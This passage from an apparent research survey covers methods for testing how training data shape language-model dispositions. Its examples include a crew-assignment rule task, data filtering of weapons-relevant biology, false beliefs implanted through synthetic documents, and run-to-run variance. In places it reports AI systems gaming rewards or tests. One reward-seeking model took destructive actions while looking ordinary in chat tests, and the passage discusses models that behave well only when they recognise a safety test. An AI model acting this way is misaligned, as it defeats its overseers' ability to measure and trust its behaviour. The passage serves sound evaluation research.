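| Recall | Which of two eligible crews does the Charter prefer? | Whether the model uses the rule or favours it |
| Stated endorsement | Should a firm keep to its fairness policy or order from a cheaper supplier? | Whether the model acts on its answer |
| Choice against a rival motive | Assign a run for which the Charter's crew is not the cheapest | How strong the preference is |
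| Choice at a rising cost | The same, with the Charter's crew at ever higher prices | Whether the tendency extends to other tasks |

A model can pass a later test without passing the first. The control arm learned to follow the Charter almost perfectly from examples alone, although it had never read a document about the Charter and presumably could not recite it. Good conduct therefore doesn't prove that a model knows the principle behind it, and a model that knows a principle may still not follow it.

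Baines and colleagues ran tests of all four kinds on two versions of their Charter-trained GLM-4.5-Air, one fine-tuned only on ambiguous assignments and the other on the mixture in which 2% favoured profit. The recall test had 14 differently worded questions on each of the seven rules for choosing a crew. The team also asked the models how they would pick a crew and counted the Charter's criteria in the answers. Other questions were set outside the invented world, such as how to break a tie between two equally qualified nurses, to see whether the Charter's rules appeared in those answers too.

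The two versions scored nearly the same on all of this and on the questions about endorsement. But in actual assignments, one chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time and the other 13%. Baines and colleagues compare this result with a model that Qi and colleagues (2026) trained to seek reward. That model took destructive actions to get reward, but chat tests could not distinguish it from an ordinary version.

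Chat tests can evidently miss a very large difference in behaviour. It is less clear that the second version's endorsement of rules was empty. The endorsement questions were about ordinary business decisions, whereas the 164 examples favouring profit were crew assignments with one-line answers. Those examples may have taught the model a narrow exception to a general preference for rules. To find out, researchers could test the conflict between rules and profit in other trades and answer formats, or ask the model which crew it ought to choose just before it makes the choice.

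A model may break a rule it can recite for reasons other than a lack of motive. Applying the Charter is harder than answering a quiz, because the model must compare several numbers for several crews in the right order, mostly without writing out its reasoning. Baines and colleagues added reminders to the prompts of 27-billion-parameter Gemma models that had trained on the Charter documents. A reminder to act as an AI dispatcher made no significant difference, and neither did an instruction that named the Charter and told the model to follow it. Compliance rose only when the prompt stated the Charter's rules in full.

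A model that was simply unwilling to follow the rules should have disregarded the full text as well, so part of the shortfall probably came from difficulty in using remembered rules. However, some of the improvement may have come from a list of rules being a more forceful instruction than a name. The team also could not tell whether the reasoning models that quoted the Charter and then chose profit had forgotten some of the rules or ignored them.

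### Raising the price

In the ordinary version of the test, the Charter's crew costs on average about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew. For the price test, Baines and colleagues fixed this ratio at a series of values. In this test, price affected the model version trained with the 2% of examples favouring profit, but not the one trained only on ambiguous examples. Price also made little difference to models whose examples all favoured the Charter.

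A simple model of such choices is

log-odds of following the rule = a − b·m,

where m is the extra price as a fraction of the cheapest quote, a is the strength of the preference when prices are equal, and b is the sensitivity to price. Suppose one arm has a = 2 and b = 0, and another has a = 4 and b = 4. At an extra price of 50%, both follow the rule 88% of the time. When the price doubles, the first arm still follows it 88% of the time and the second only 50%. A test at one price would show no difference between these arms, and an average over many prices would depend on which prices the researchers included.

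The 13% applies to one range of prices and would probably have been higher with narrower margins. Baines and colleagues widened the range while developing the task because the profit motive did not show up reliably in the models' choices when margins were narrow.

In this task, an imaginary employer bears the loss. A developer worried about self-preservation would need to vary something closer to that motive, such as how much of its assigned goal a model must give up to accept being replaced.

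### Taking knowledge away and giving it back

If a behaviour depends on knowledge, removing that knowledge from pretraining should remove the behaviour, and supplying the knowledge in the prompt should restore it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did both with biology relevant to weapons, using models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 550 billion tokens and given no separate instruction tuning.

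The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical words and phrases. This removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. The weak filter treated pretraining documents the same way, but kept a flagged midtraining document if a classifier judged it harmless.

To measure what the models knew, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option biology questions meant as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model can score well above chance on this set without reading the questions. Always choosing the longest option gives a score of 46%, and three other language models each got at least half of the questions right when they saw only the options. The team therefore set aside the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly from the options alone.

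| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 answerable from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |

Random guessing scores 25%, so on the 868 more demanding questions the filters removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. General ability hardly changed. The weakly filtered model scored 44.7% on MMLU, a broad academic exam, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered model, and it scored slightly higher on three tests of common sense and reading.

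The filtered models may have even less knowledge than the table suggests. In another version of the test, the team showed the model each answer option separately, measured the probability the model assigned to it, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable option as the model's choice. The filtered models then did no better than guessing, so much of what remained of their multiple-choice score probably came from comparing the options with one another.

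O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. Models protected only by post-training methods lost their protection more than ten times sooner. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores.

Supplying the information in the prompt, however, undid the effect of the filter. The team had a language model write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. The filter had left them without the knowledge but still able and disposed to use it when it was supplied, and nothing in their training had taught them to refuse.

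Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations on chosen topics, gave the opposite pattern. Filtered models that had also gone through it did badly even with the answer in the prompt. When the team used circuit breaking without filtering, the protection quickly wore off during further training on Wikipedia text. A low score without the abstract could therefore mean either that the model lacked the knowledge or that something blocked its use, and the team could tell which by putting the answer in the prompt and by training the model further.

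Researchers could use the same method on models trained on different writing about AI. They could give Tice and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models a short, neutral explanation of deception, oversight and shutdown before each question. If the gap between the models closed, ignorance would be the likely cause. If it remained, the models probably differ in disposition. The explanation might itself suggest misbehaviour, so the test would also need a passage of equal length on another subject as a control.

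### Whether filtering works on dispositions

Filtering left the biology models with a lasting gap in knowledge, but in the work on toxic text and harmful requests, models trained on more bad text sometimes became safer after post-training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus, so a filter can remove nearly all of its sources, whereas toxicity and a tendency to comply with harmful requests need no precise knowledge and can be picked up from almost any text.

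They tested this on two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, one with ordinary pretraining and one pretrained on text filtered for harmful content. After further training on about 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the other. When a prompt contained several examples of compliance, the filtered model was considerably more likely to comply than the other.

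The contrast fits the hypothesis, but the two sets of models differ in much more than the target of the filter. The biology models have about four times as many parameters, had no instruction tuning, and were tested on factual knowledge. The grader for the other pair scored both whether a model tried to comply and how well it succeeded, which mixes disposition with ability. A cleaner experiment would instruction-tune the biology models, then separately measure how often they try to answer dangerous questions and how often they answer correctly. If the hypothesis is right, filtering should lower the rate of correct answers much more than the rate of attempts.

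The filtered model in Tice and colleagues' study is a possible counterexample, because removing writing about AI from its training data lowered its rate of misaligned answers. It is a counterexample only if the improvement reflects a disposition, and the test with a neutral explanation would help determine whether it does.

### Recalling a claim and believing it

Whether a model treats a document's claim as true is a separate question from whether it can recall the claim or acts on it. People can describe a novel's plot in detail without believing it, and a model might likewise learn from synthetic documents only that such documents exist.

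Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a model can come to hold a false belief, using 24 false statements that ranged from plausible news to a law of gravity that contradicts basic physics. They tried three ways of implanting each statement in Llama 3.3 70B: a persuasive system prompt, a direct edit to the weights that store a fact, and training on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with the statement, mixed with an equal number of web pages.

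Researchers measured the depth of a model's belief in three ways. First, they tested whether the model used the belief in tasks that never mention it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F, had to write the software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they tested whether the belief withstood challenge, such as when they told the model in the prompt that it had just been trained on something false, or when another model argued against the belief for four turns. Third, they tested whether the model's activations represented the statement in the same way as things it really knew.

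Direct edits did badly on tests of all three kinds. The prompted models used the false statement in their tasks about as readily as the models trained on documents, but often gave it up when challenged. The document-trained models mostly kept their false beliefs, and some tried to persuade the other model that it was the one in error. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a test on Qwen3-32B. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to close the gap by training models to accept facts from a specially marked prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the models still gave up these beliefs more easily over several turns of argument than beliefs learned from documents.

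Plausibility limited what training could instil. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Whether this model "believes" the law depends on which test one counts. When comparing arms, it therefore helps to repeat a test after challenging the model. A difference that disappears when both arms are told to disregard their training data is closer to the effect of a prompt than to a settled tendency.

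The evidence from activations is harder to interpret. A standard truth probe classified false statements as true whether they came from a prompt or from documents, so it did not distinguish the shallow beliefs from the deep ones. A stricter probe, which searched for any single direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths, distinguished all but the most plausible falsehoods. But Slocum and colleagues point out that this probe may have detected the wording of the synthetic documents rather than disbelief, because those documents use more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

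These results come from a model that had already finished post-training, so they don't show that a belief from midtraining would survive post-training. They also concern facts, and Slocum and colleagues warn that values may behave differently. A document in which an AI keeps a promise teaches a fact about what AIs do and perhaps also a norm about what they should do, and a model could believe the fact without adopting the norm.

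The phrasing of the documents matters too, because models can learn imperfectly from documents that contain negations. Baines and colleagues note this problem, so their prompts for the Charter documents never had the writing models name the profit rule in order to deny it. The documents of Tice and colleagues did explain why the AI rejected the bad alternative, so a careful recall test would check that the model remembers which option the AI chose, not just which options it discussed.

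### Familiarity with the answer format

Even a well-chosen question gives a misleading result if one arm is better at answering in the required form. O'Brien and colleagues cite a finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) that much of the difference in scores between language models comes from familiarity with the type of test. A data filter could accidentally create such a difference if it removed exam questions along with dangerous biology.

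To test whether unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format explained the gap between their unfiltered and weakly filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues trained both on the same 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. On the 868 more demanding biology questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap stayed just under 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format can't have caused much of it.

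Sometimes the problem is severe enough to prevent a comparison. *It's All Training* (2026) compares three models of 600 million parameters that differ only in their pretraining corpus. One used SYNTH, a synthetic corpus written from Wikipedia articles that includes questions, answers and worked reasoning. Another used Wikipedia itself, and the third used a collection of educational PDFs. These last two produced no valid answers to multiple-choice questions, so the researchers trained them on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 exam questions. The SYNTH model still led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones.

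This extra training made the comparison possible, but it also meant that the models' post-training differed, since the SYNTH model had none. It probably did not remove the whole handicap. After training on tens of thousands of MMLU-format questions, both web-text models still scored at chance on MMLU, which could mean that they lacked the knowledge or had not learned to match an answer with its letter. The lead on open-ended questions is better evidence of a real difference. Giving all three models the same conversations and exam questions would have made the comparison stricter.

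Multiple-choice tests can also miss a difference. When the researchers removed the worked reasoning from SYNTH and retrained the model, its multiple-choice score barely changed (41.8% against 42.2%), but its score on open-ended questions fell from 24.3% to 22.0%. Most of the loss was in truthfulness and specialised reasoning. Two arms that score the same on a two-option safety test might similarly differ when they write their own answers.

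In the crew task, for example, format changes the apparent effect on disposition. The table gives GLM-4.5-Air's choices, as percentages of all answers, after general instruction tuning but before any training on assignments.

| Midtraining | Charter's crew | Cheapest crew | Another crew | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter documents | 33 | 14 | 26 | 26 |
| Ordinary text | 16 | 7 | 20 | 57 |
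| Coin documents | 19 | 30 | 23 | 29 |

Before fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the Charter documents seem mainly to have made the model better at giving a readable answer, perhaps because half of them worked through specific assignments. The model chose the Charter's crew 33% of the time in the Charter arm, compared with 16% in the control, but the rate at which it chose the cheapest crew also doubled. In both arms, it chose the Charter's crew a little over twice as often as the cheapest one. The Coin documents, by contrast, clearly changed the balance between the two motives. The Charter arm and the control showed a large difference in how they weighed the motives only after the fine-tuning, when nearly all answers were readable.

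The easiest safeguard is to report unreadable answers separately, as Baines and colleagues do in their full results. To check whether their fixed one-line answer format had influenced the main results, they also trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on answers in many different styles. The effects of midtraining were much the same.

### Overlap between documents and test

A test of disposition can become a test of memory if its items resemble the training text too closely. The usual precaution is to search the training data for the test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes such a search across 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items. Besides matching identical stretches of text, which alone would have missed paraphrases, the search retrieved near-duplicates and assessed whether pairs of tasks had the same meaning.

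That search compared the problems but not their reference answers, which makes sense for coding and mathematics. For documents about AI behaviour, the search should include the answers, because a model learns from such documents which option the AI takes and why. A document and a test item may therefore share the same choice and reasoning even if they describe quite different events.

Resemblance is a matter of degree, so removing every close match would not settle the question. Testing at several levels of similarity to the documents is more informative. Tice and colleagues did this with one set of questions that had inspired their documents and another that had not. Baines and colleagues kept 10 of their 100 prompt layouts for testing, which rules out memorised layouts but keeps the task the same. Their questions about nurses and suppliers were much less similar. An effect that appears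 only on very similar items is weak evidence of a general disposition, though it may still be useful to a developer who expects those situations.

Training on documents about a test's subject can raise a model's score even when the documents are false. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite dangerous biology papers with false content, then added the results to midtraining to try to lower the filtered models' scores further. The scores often rose instead. The false papers cannot have taught the correct answers, and the team suspect that they made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at exploiting patterns in the answer options. Documents about misbehaving AI might similarly make a model better at questions about AI safety. To detect this, researchers can include test questions on the same subject whose correct answers are unrelated to good or bad behaviour,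 and check whether the arms differ on them.

### Recognising a test

A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Safety tests tend to contain things that real work rarely does, such as an email that reveals a useful secret at just the right moment. Documents about AI safety describe many such set-ups, so a model trained on them could recognise more tests than its control and score better without behaving any better in ordinary use. OpenAI raised this possibility for its own midtrained models. A competing explanation is that the documents make alignment more salient to the model, in which case it should also behave better outside tests.

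One control is to run each scenario in two versions, with cues suggesting either a test or real use. If Y is the rate of good behaviour, the quantity

[Y_A(test) − Y_A(real)] − [Y_B(test) − Y_B(real)]

is the part of arm A's advantage over arm B that depends on the cues. If A leads by 20 points when the scenario looks like a test and by 5 when it looks real, then 15 points depend on them. A result near zero is reassuring only if the cues work, and they may not, because a prompt which insists that nobody is watching is itself typical of tests.

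More natural material, such as OpenAI's replayed ChatGPT conversations, avoids that problem, although conversations chosen to draw out deception may still look unusual. Researchers can also measure test recognition directly by mixing test prompts with records of real use and asking each arm to tell them apart. If the arms do this equally well, recognition is less likely to explain a difference in their behaviour. A small model might do poorly only because it has trouble with the question.

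When models write out their reasoning, researchers can count how often each arm mentions a test and compare its behaviour with and without such a mention. That comparison isn't randomised, so the scenarios that prompt a mention may differ in other ways, such as how blatant the temptation is. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

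## Repeated runs and how much of a difference is chance

Most of the pretraining effects described so far are differences between two individual models. If researchers retrained both models with new random seeds, the difference would be larger or smaller, and a small one might change sign. Error bars are supposed to indicate how much the difference would vary, but most published ones include only the variation from the test or only the variation from post-training.

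### Where chance enters

Pretraining starts from random weights and uses documents in a random order. Post-training also uses its examples in a random order, and in RL the model samples the answers it trains on. Test scores also depend on the choice of questions, the wording of the prompts and, unless the model always picks its most probable token, the sampling of its answers.

Suppose an arm has R pretraining runs, each post-trained S times, and each finished model answers K versions of the prompts. If the errors at the three levels are independent, the variance of the arm's average score is

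σ²_pre/R + σ²_post/(RS) + σ²_test/(RSK).

With only one pretraining run (R = 1), extra prompts and post-training seeds shrink the last two terms but leave the first unchanged. They also can't be used to estimate σ_pre, which requires at least two pretraining runs.

| Study | Runs of the pretraining intervention | Runs of post-training | What the error bars cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | One per arm | One per arm | Eight prompt versions |
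| Lu and colleagues | One per branch | Three seeds | SFT, later training and testing |
| Baines and colleagues | One in most cases | One in most cases | Test problems, in the Python 4 results |

Error bars of the third kind can be very narrow. In the crew task, the model that chose the Charter's crew 13% of the time made 3,000 decisions. If the decisions were independent, a 95% interval would run from about 12% to 14%. That interval applies to the same model on new assignments, but a model midtrained again on the same documents could fall well outside it.

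Agreement between related arms can partly make up for the lack of repeats. The small dose of conflicting examples weakened the effect of midtraining in three base models and at several amounts of documents, each with its own training run. All of the arms that Tice and colleagues trained on documents about well-behaved AI also ended up better than the unfiltered arm. Chance is unlikely to explain either pattern.

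Comparisons that share a control are also not fully independent. There was only one unfiltered run, so if it happened to give unusually many misaligned answers, every other arm would look better by comparison.

### How much pretraining runs differ

Estimating σ_pre requires pretraining the same model several times. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did this at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It added nine runs at each size to an existing one, for 50 in total. Every run used the same 300-billion-token corpus and the same settings, but the seed changed both the initial weights and how documents were combined into batches.

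Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across models of the same size, except in two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, where the training loss suddenly jumped and performance dropped. If one run in five fails like this, a comparison between two runs has a 36% chance of including at least one failure. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, and researchers who watch the training loss would probably notice the problem.

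The models' individual answers were much less consistent than their average scores. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and p_e is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. With four answer options and chance agreement of 25%, this means that two runs give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. They can have nearly equal accuracy and still disagree on more than a third of the test.

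Disagreements of this kind mostly cancel in an average over many questions, which helps explain why accuracy is stable. They might not cancel for a disposition. If one seed produces a model slightly more inclined to refuse, its answers to all the harmful requests shift in the same direction, and averaging over more requests doesn't remove the shift.

The gender bias tests come closest to measuring a disposition, and their scores varied a lot between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the variation comes more from small or poorly written tests than from real differences in bias. An unreliable test is also a problem when comparing two arms, because it can produce a gap between models that behave alike.

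Tice and colleagues cite this work as a reason to expect stable results from single runs. It supports that expectation for the capability scores of base models, but its largest model has about a seventeenth as many parameters as theirs, and none of the repeated runs went through post-training. Repeating runs at a size similar to theirs is possible but expensive. van der Wal and colleagues mention that Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different random seeds on 210 billion tokens each, but did not release the intermediate checkpoints.

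### What three seeds can establish

Lu and colleagues repeated their post-training, so readers can calculate intervals for the protection (the web branch's loss of refusals minus the safety branch's). If n seeds give an average protection d with a standard deviation s, the 95% interval is

d ± t · s/√n.

With three seeds, t is 4.30 instead of the familiar 1.96, because three values give only a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

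| Comparison | Protection | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, DPO, fork at 49 billion tokens | 8.2 | 0.9 | 6.0 to 10.4 |
| OLMo, DPO, fork at 504 billion tokens | 3.0 | 4.5 | −8.2 to 14.2 |
| OLMo, GRPO on common divisors | 10.8 | 1.0 | 8.3 to 13.3 |
| OLMo, GRPO on Countdown | 7.7 | 3.4 | −0.7 to 16.1 |
| Pythia, DPO | 14.8 | 1.5 | 11.1 to 18.5 |

The paper reports three seeds for every row except the second. Assuming the second row also used three, its standard error is 2.6 points, and its interval includes both zero and 9.1, the matching estimate from the early fork. The result for the middle fork is therefore consistent with either no protection or protection that has not weakened. With five seeds and the same average and spread, the interval would still include zero, running from about −3 to 9.

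The Countdown interval also just includes zero. That experiment alone would be weak evidence that the effect extends to RL, and most of the support comes from the common-divisor task.

Comparing the two branches seed by seed can remove variation that they share. On common divisors, the loss of refusals had a standard deviation of 2.8 points in the web branch and 3.3 in the safety branch. If the two varied independently, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 4.3, but it was 1.0. Evidently, seeds that led to a large loss in one branch also did so in the other. Pairing did not help on Countdown, where the standard deviation of the difference was 3.4, compared with the 2.9 expected if the branches varied independently. With three seeds, either result could be partly due to chance.

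All of these intervals measure variation from repeating post-training on the same base models. If retraining the final window changed a branch's loss of refusals with a standard deviation of σ, the gap between two branches would have a standard deviation of √2·σ. σ would have to be about 3 points for the 8.2-point gap to be only two standard deviations from zero.

The paper has some indirect evidence that σ is smaller than this. A separate arm, trained on the safety text only once, gave a mean protection of 8.3 points, against 9.1 for the full window in the same set of reruns. The Pythia result also came from newly trained windows. A direct repeat would be better evidence, because these runs also changed the dose or the model.

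### What shared starting weights preserve

Two arms should be easier to compare if they start from the same weights and see their shared data in the same order. Research on subliminal learning provides some evidence on whether this makes them respond alike to later training. In this research, a student model picks up a preference from a teacher model by training on data that seem unrelated to that preference.

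In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned small models to favour an animal, such as dogs, and had them generate number sequences. They then trained student models on those numbers, and control students on numbers from a model without the added preference. A student counted as a success if it gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. The table shows the results for Pythia models with 160 million parameters, across many training settings.

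| What teacher and student share | Successful students | Median gain among successes |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

These results show that the preference can transfer between models with different initial weights, although earlier work had suggested that it could not. Sharing initial weights clearly helped in Pythia, but it did not help in OLMo models with about a billion parameters. In those OLMo models, the success rate for pairs with different corpora was 37% whether or not they shared initial weights, and the rate for pairs that shared only a corpus was 48%. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its numbers, pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage.

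The Pythia table covers tens of thousands of students but only a few pretrained models. The row for shared data order depends on two models that the team retrained with new initial weights, so the difference between 16% and 19% is weak evidence about whether data order matters.

The team retrained those models because three released models in the PolyPythias collection were supposed to differ from the original only in their initial weights, but their weights exactly matched the original's by the first saved step. Tang and colleagues conclude that the weights had been reset while the optimiser, the algorithm that updates them, kept a record of the first gradient from the old weights. By the end of training, these models were about as far from the original as models trained on reshuffled data. The finding doesn't undermine the main comparison by van der Wal and colleagues, which used runs with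 both seeds changed. Tang and colleagues checked three of those runs and found that their initial weights differed.

They also retrained the original model with the same seeds and software version, but on eight GPUs instead of 32. A preference passed between this copy and the original only about as well as it did between models that had the same initial weights but saw the data in different orders. Different hardware adds numbers in a different order, which causes tiny rounding differences that can accumulate over a long run.

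In paired experiments with arms trained from scratch, sharing initial weights takes no extra effort and may help, but researchers shouldn't expect a shared seed to cancel most of the chance variation. A late fork is probably safer because the branches have less time to diverge. The arms also need the same hardware and software. Another of the team's copies used a newer version of the training software that lowered the learning rate more slowly, and its ability to pass on and acquire preferences developed differently than in the other copies.

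The third implication is that post-training every arm on answers saved from one arm could pass that arm's dispositions to its control arm, even if the answers look harmless. Forked arms may be especially susceptible because they have so much in common. Answers from an unrelated model would be safer, but not completely safe, because preferences sometimes transferred between model families too.

### Getting more from a few runs

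Even one or two extra pairs of runs narrow the 95% interval a great deal. It extends about 9 standard deviations to either side of the average with two pairs, 2.5 with three and 1.2 with five. Both arms of a pair should use the same seed, and each new pair should use a new one. Researchers can then calculate one difference per pair and use the formula above, as long as each pair repeats the pretraining intervention and not just the post-training.

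Such repeats take less compute when runs fork from a shared checkpoint. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, two more copies of both main branches would take 2 billion tokens, plus post-training, whereas the shared checkpoint took 49 billion. The latest document stage tested by Tice and colleagues used 1 billion tokens after 550 billion of earlier training, so repeating it would also take relatively little compute.

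Repeated forks can't measure variation in the training before the fork. If the shared checkpoint came from an unusual run, every branch shares that run's peculiarities. Some branches should therefore start from a second pretraining run. PolyPythias provides ten runs at each of its sizes, with 154 checkpoints per run, but its models are small and may be too weak for many safety tests.

Testing many checkpoints takes less compute than training more models and can reveal differences in timing. In the number experiments, the transfer of preferences rose sharply late in pretraining, but at different steps in different runs. Two arms compared at a single step might differ only because the rise came sooner in one of them. But successive checkpoints share most of their training history, so ten checkpoints from one run don't count as ten runs.

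Researchers should also decide before training which comparison matters most, which test will measure it, and how large a difference would be important. Four arms give six possible pairs, and testing them under three system prompts gives 18 comparisons. Even if the corpus had no effect, we would expect about one of the 18 to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. To claim that two arms match, researchers need to set in advance how small a difference counts as a match. In Lu and colleagues' study, the refusal rates of the web and safety branches differed by 1.3 points after SFT (p = 0.069). With three seeds, a p-value above 0.05 doesn't establish that the rates were equal.

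A study that runs several tests can correct for their number. After DPO, Lu and colleagues compared the safety branch with five others and obtained p-values of 0.002, 0.012, 0.014, 0.018 and 0.59. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.01, and only the comparison with the web branch passes. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on until one fails. Four comparisons then pass, one of them very narrowly (0.012 against 0.0125). But the team also ran the same five comparisons before DPO. If all ten count as one set, only the web comparison passes under either method, so researchers need to decide which tests belong together before they see the results.

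## Series of models of different sizes

Repeated runs show how much an effect varies by chance, but only at the size of model that the researchers repeat. Most controlled pretraining experiments use models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and the largest companies' models are much bigger. To find out whether an effect depends on size, researchers can train the same two arms at several sizes, give every model the same post-training, and plot the pretraining effect itself. For models with N parameters, the effect is

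Δ(N) = Y(P(A_N)) − Y(P(B_N)),

where A_N and B_N are the two arms at that size. Plotting one arm alone would not be enough, because larger models might give fewer misaligned answers in both arms while the gap between them stayed the same.

The smaller models in such a series together take much less compute than the largest. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If D grows in proportion to N, doubling the size of the model quadruples the compute, so models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters together take about a third as much as one with 8 billion. Pretraining a small model is also fairly cheap by now. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens using consumer graphics cards, at an estimated compute cost of less than $6,900.

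### Which arm wins, and by how much

A small experiment can predict which of two corpora will do better at a larger model size, or by how much. Suppose a large model would score 61% if trained on corpus A and 60% if trained on corpus B. A forecast of 58% for A and 57% for B is 3 points too low on both scores but ranks the corpora correctly, while a forecast of 60% for A and 61% for B is off by only 1 point on each score but ranks them incorrectly.

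*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often small models' scores correctly predict which of two corpora is better for training a larger model. The team pretrained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each combination. For each of the 300 possible pairs of corpora, they treated the one with the higher average score at 1 billion parameters as better, and counted how often the smaller models' scores gave the same ranking. Rankings at 150 million parameters were correct about 80% of the time. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so models of this size needed only about 2% of the compute of the largest ones.

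A ranking at one size has to fail when one corpus overtakes another at some larger size. In principle, a curve fitted to several sizes could anticipate this. The team fitted the prediction error L as a function of compute C, then accuracy as a function of L:

L(C) = A/C^α + E,

Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this curve-fitting method, and none picked winners better than comparing models at a single small size did for the same compute. The fitted curves may have added as much error as they removed. The observed trends crossed often, but the researchers could not easily tell real crossings from noise.

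Some of the wrong picks may come from noise in the large models. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points for some corpora on most tests. With three seeds per corpus and that much variation, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it is uncertain which corpus in a close pair is better.

Noise this large also matters for claims that a small difference survived post-training. Luo and colleagues compared two recipes for the second phase of pretraining, which differed in data order, learning rate and whether they averaged the last checkpoints. After identical SFT, the two recipes' scores differed by 1.8 and 2.0 points on school mathematics with two SFT datasets, and by an average of 1.2 points over 15 benchmarks with a third dataset. Each gap is averaged over three SFT runs, but all three comparisons start from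 the same two base models. If pretraining runs vary as much here as the noisier ones in *DataDecide*, a chance difference between those two models could explain all three gaps.

Changing the measure can make small models more informative. On two programming tests, nearly every small model fails, so accuracy is almost useless for judging which corpus is better. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability that the model assigned to a correct answer, small models correctly predicted the better corpus about 80% of the time. A similar change might help with dispositions, because a small model could assign a slightly higher probability to refusing without refusing any more often. But the team note that a model may assign more probability to every answer, right or wrong, because it has read more about the subject. Researchers would have to compare the probability of the aligned answer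 with that of the misaligned one to avoid mistaking familiarity for disposition.

### How training settings change the ranking

The 80% figure also depends on how the small models were trained. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained 125-million-parameter models on a web corpus and on a version of it with stricter removal of repeated text. The original corpus gave better results on both prediction error and benchmarks at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both at a slightly higher rate.

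A single training step shows how this can happen. Let g be the gradient of the training loss, g_val the gradient of the loss on the test text, H the curvature of the test loss, and η the learning rate. One step changes the test loss by approximately

−η g_val·g + (η²/2) gᵀHg.

The first term measures how well the training text pushes the model in the direction that lowers the test loss. The second is the increase in loss from overshooting, which grows with the square of the learning rate. In an invented example, corpus A changes the loss by −η + 2η² and corpus B by −0.8η + 0.5η². A lowers the loss more at η = 0.1 (0.080 against 0.075), but B lowers it more at η = 0.2 (0.14 against 0.12).

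Wang and colleagues ranked 23 corpora using large models, tuning the learning rate to each corpus as developers usually do. They compared this ranking with one from small models that all used the same settings. When the small models used standard learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75, where 1 means identical order. Lowering their rate to less than 10⁻⁴ raised the correlation above 0.92 for all three model families. They recommend training small models at rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They also prove that, for a simplified type of wide network, a small enough rate ranks two corpora in the order of their best achievable loss.

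Wang and colleagues criticise *DataDecide* for using the same settings for every corpus at a given model size, because its rankings might not hold under other settings. The criticism is fair. Both studies also share a limitation: their largest models had at most about a billion parameters, so neither tests predictions for models of the size that companies release.

Both studies measured the capability of base models, and their results may not carry over to dispositions. Larger models are usually more capable whatever the corpus, but a tendency to deceive or refuse does not consistently rise or fall with size. Post-training can reverse the order of two arms, as it did for toxicity. The low learning rate may not help with dispositions, because at such rates the ranking mainly reflects how closely the training text resembles the test text. A disposition that a model has to infer from many documents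 might not develop at all at those rates.

### The crew task at four sizes

Baines and colleagues varied both model size and dose in their crew task, where an AI clerk can follow the Charter's rules or choose the cheapest crew. The three smaller models are from Google's Gemma 3 family, and the largest is GLM-4.5-Air. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of choices that followed the Charter, first for the model midtrained on Charter documents and then for the control. All the models had the ambiguous fine-tuning, which fits both motives.

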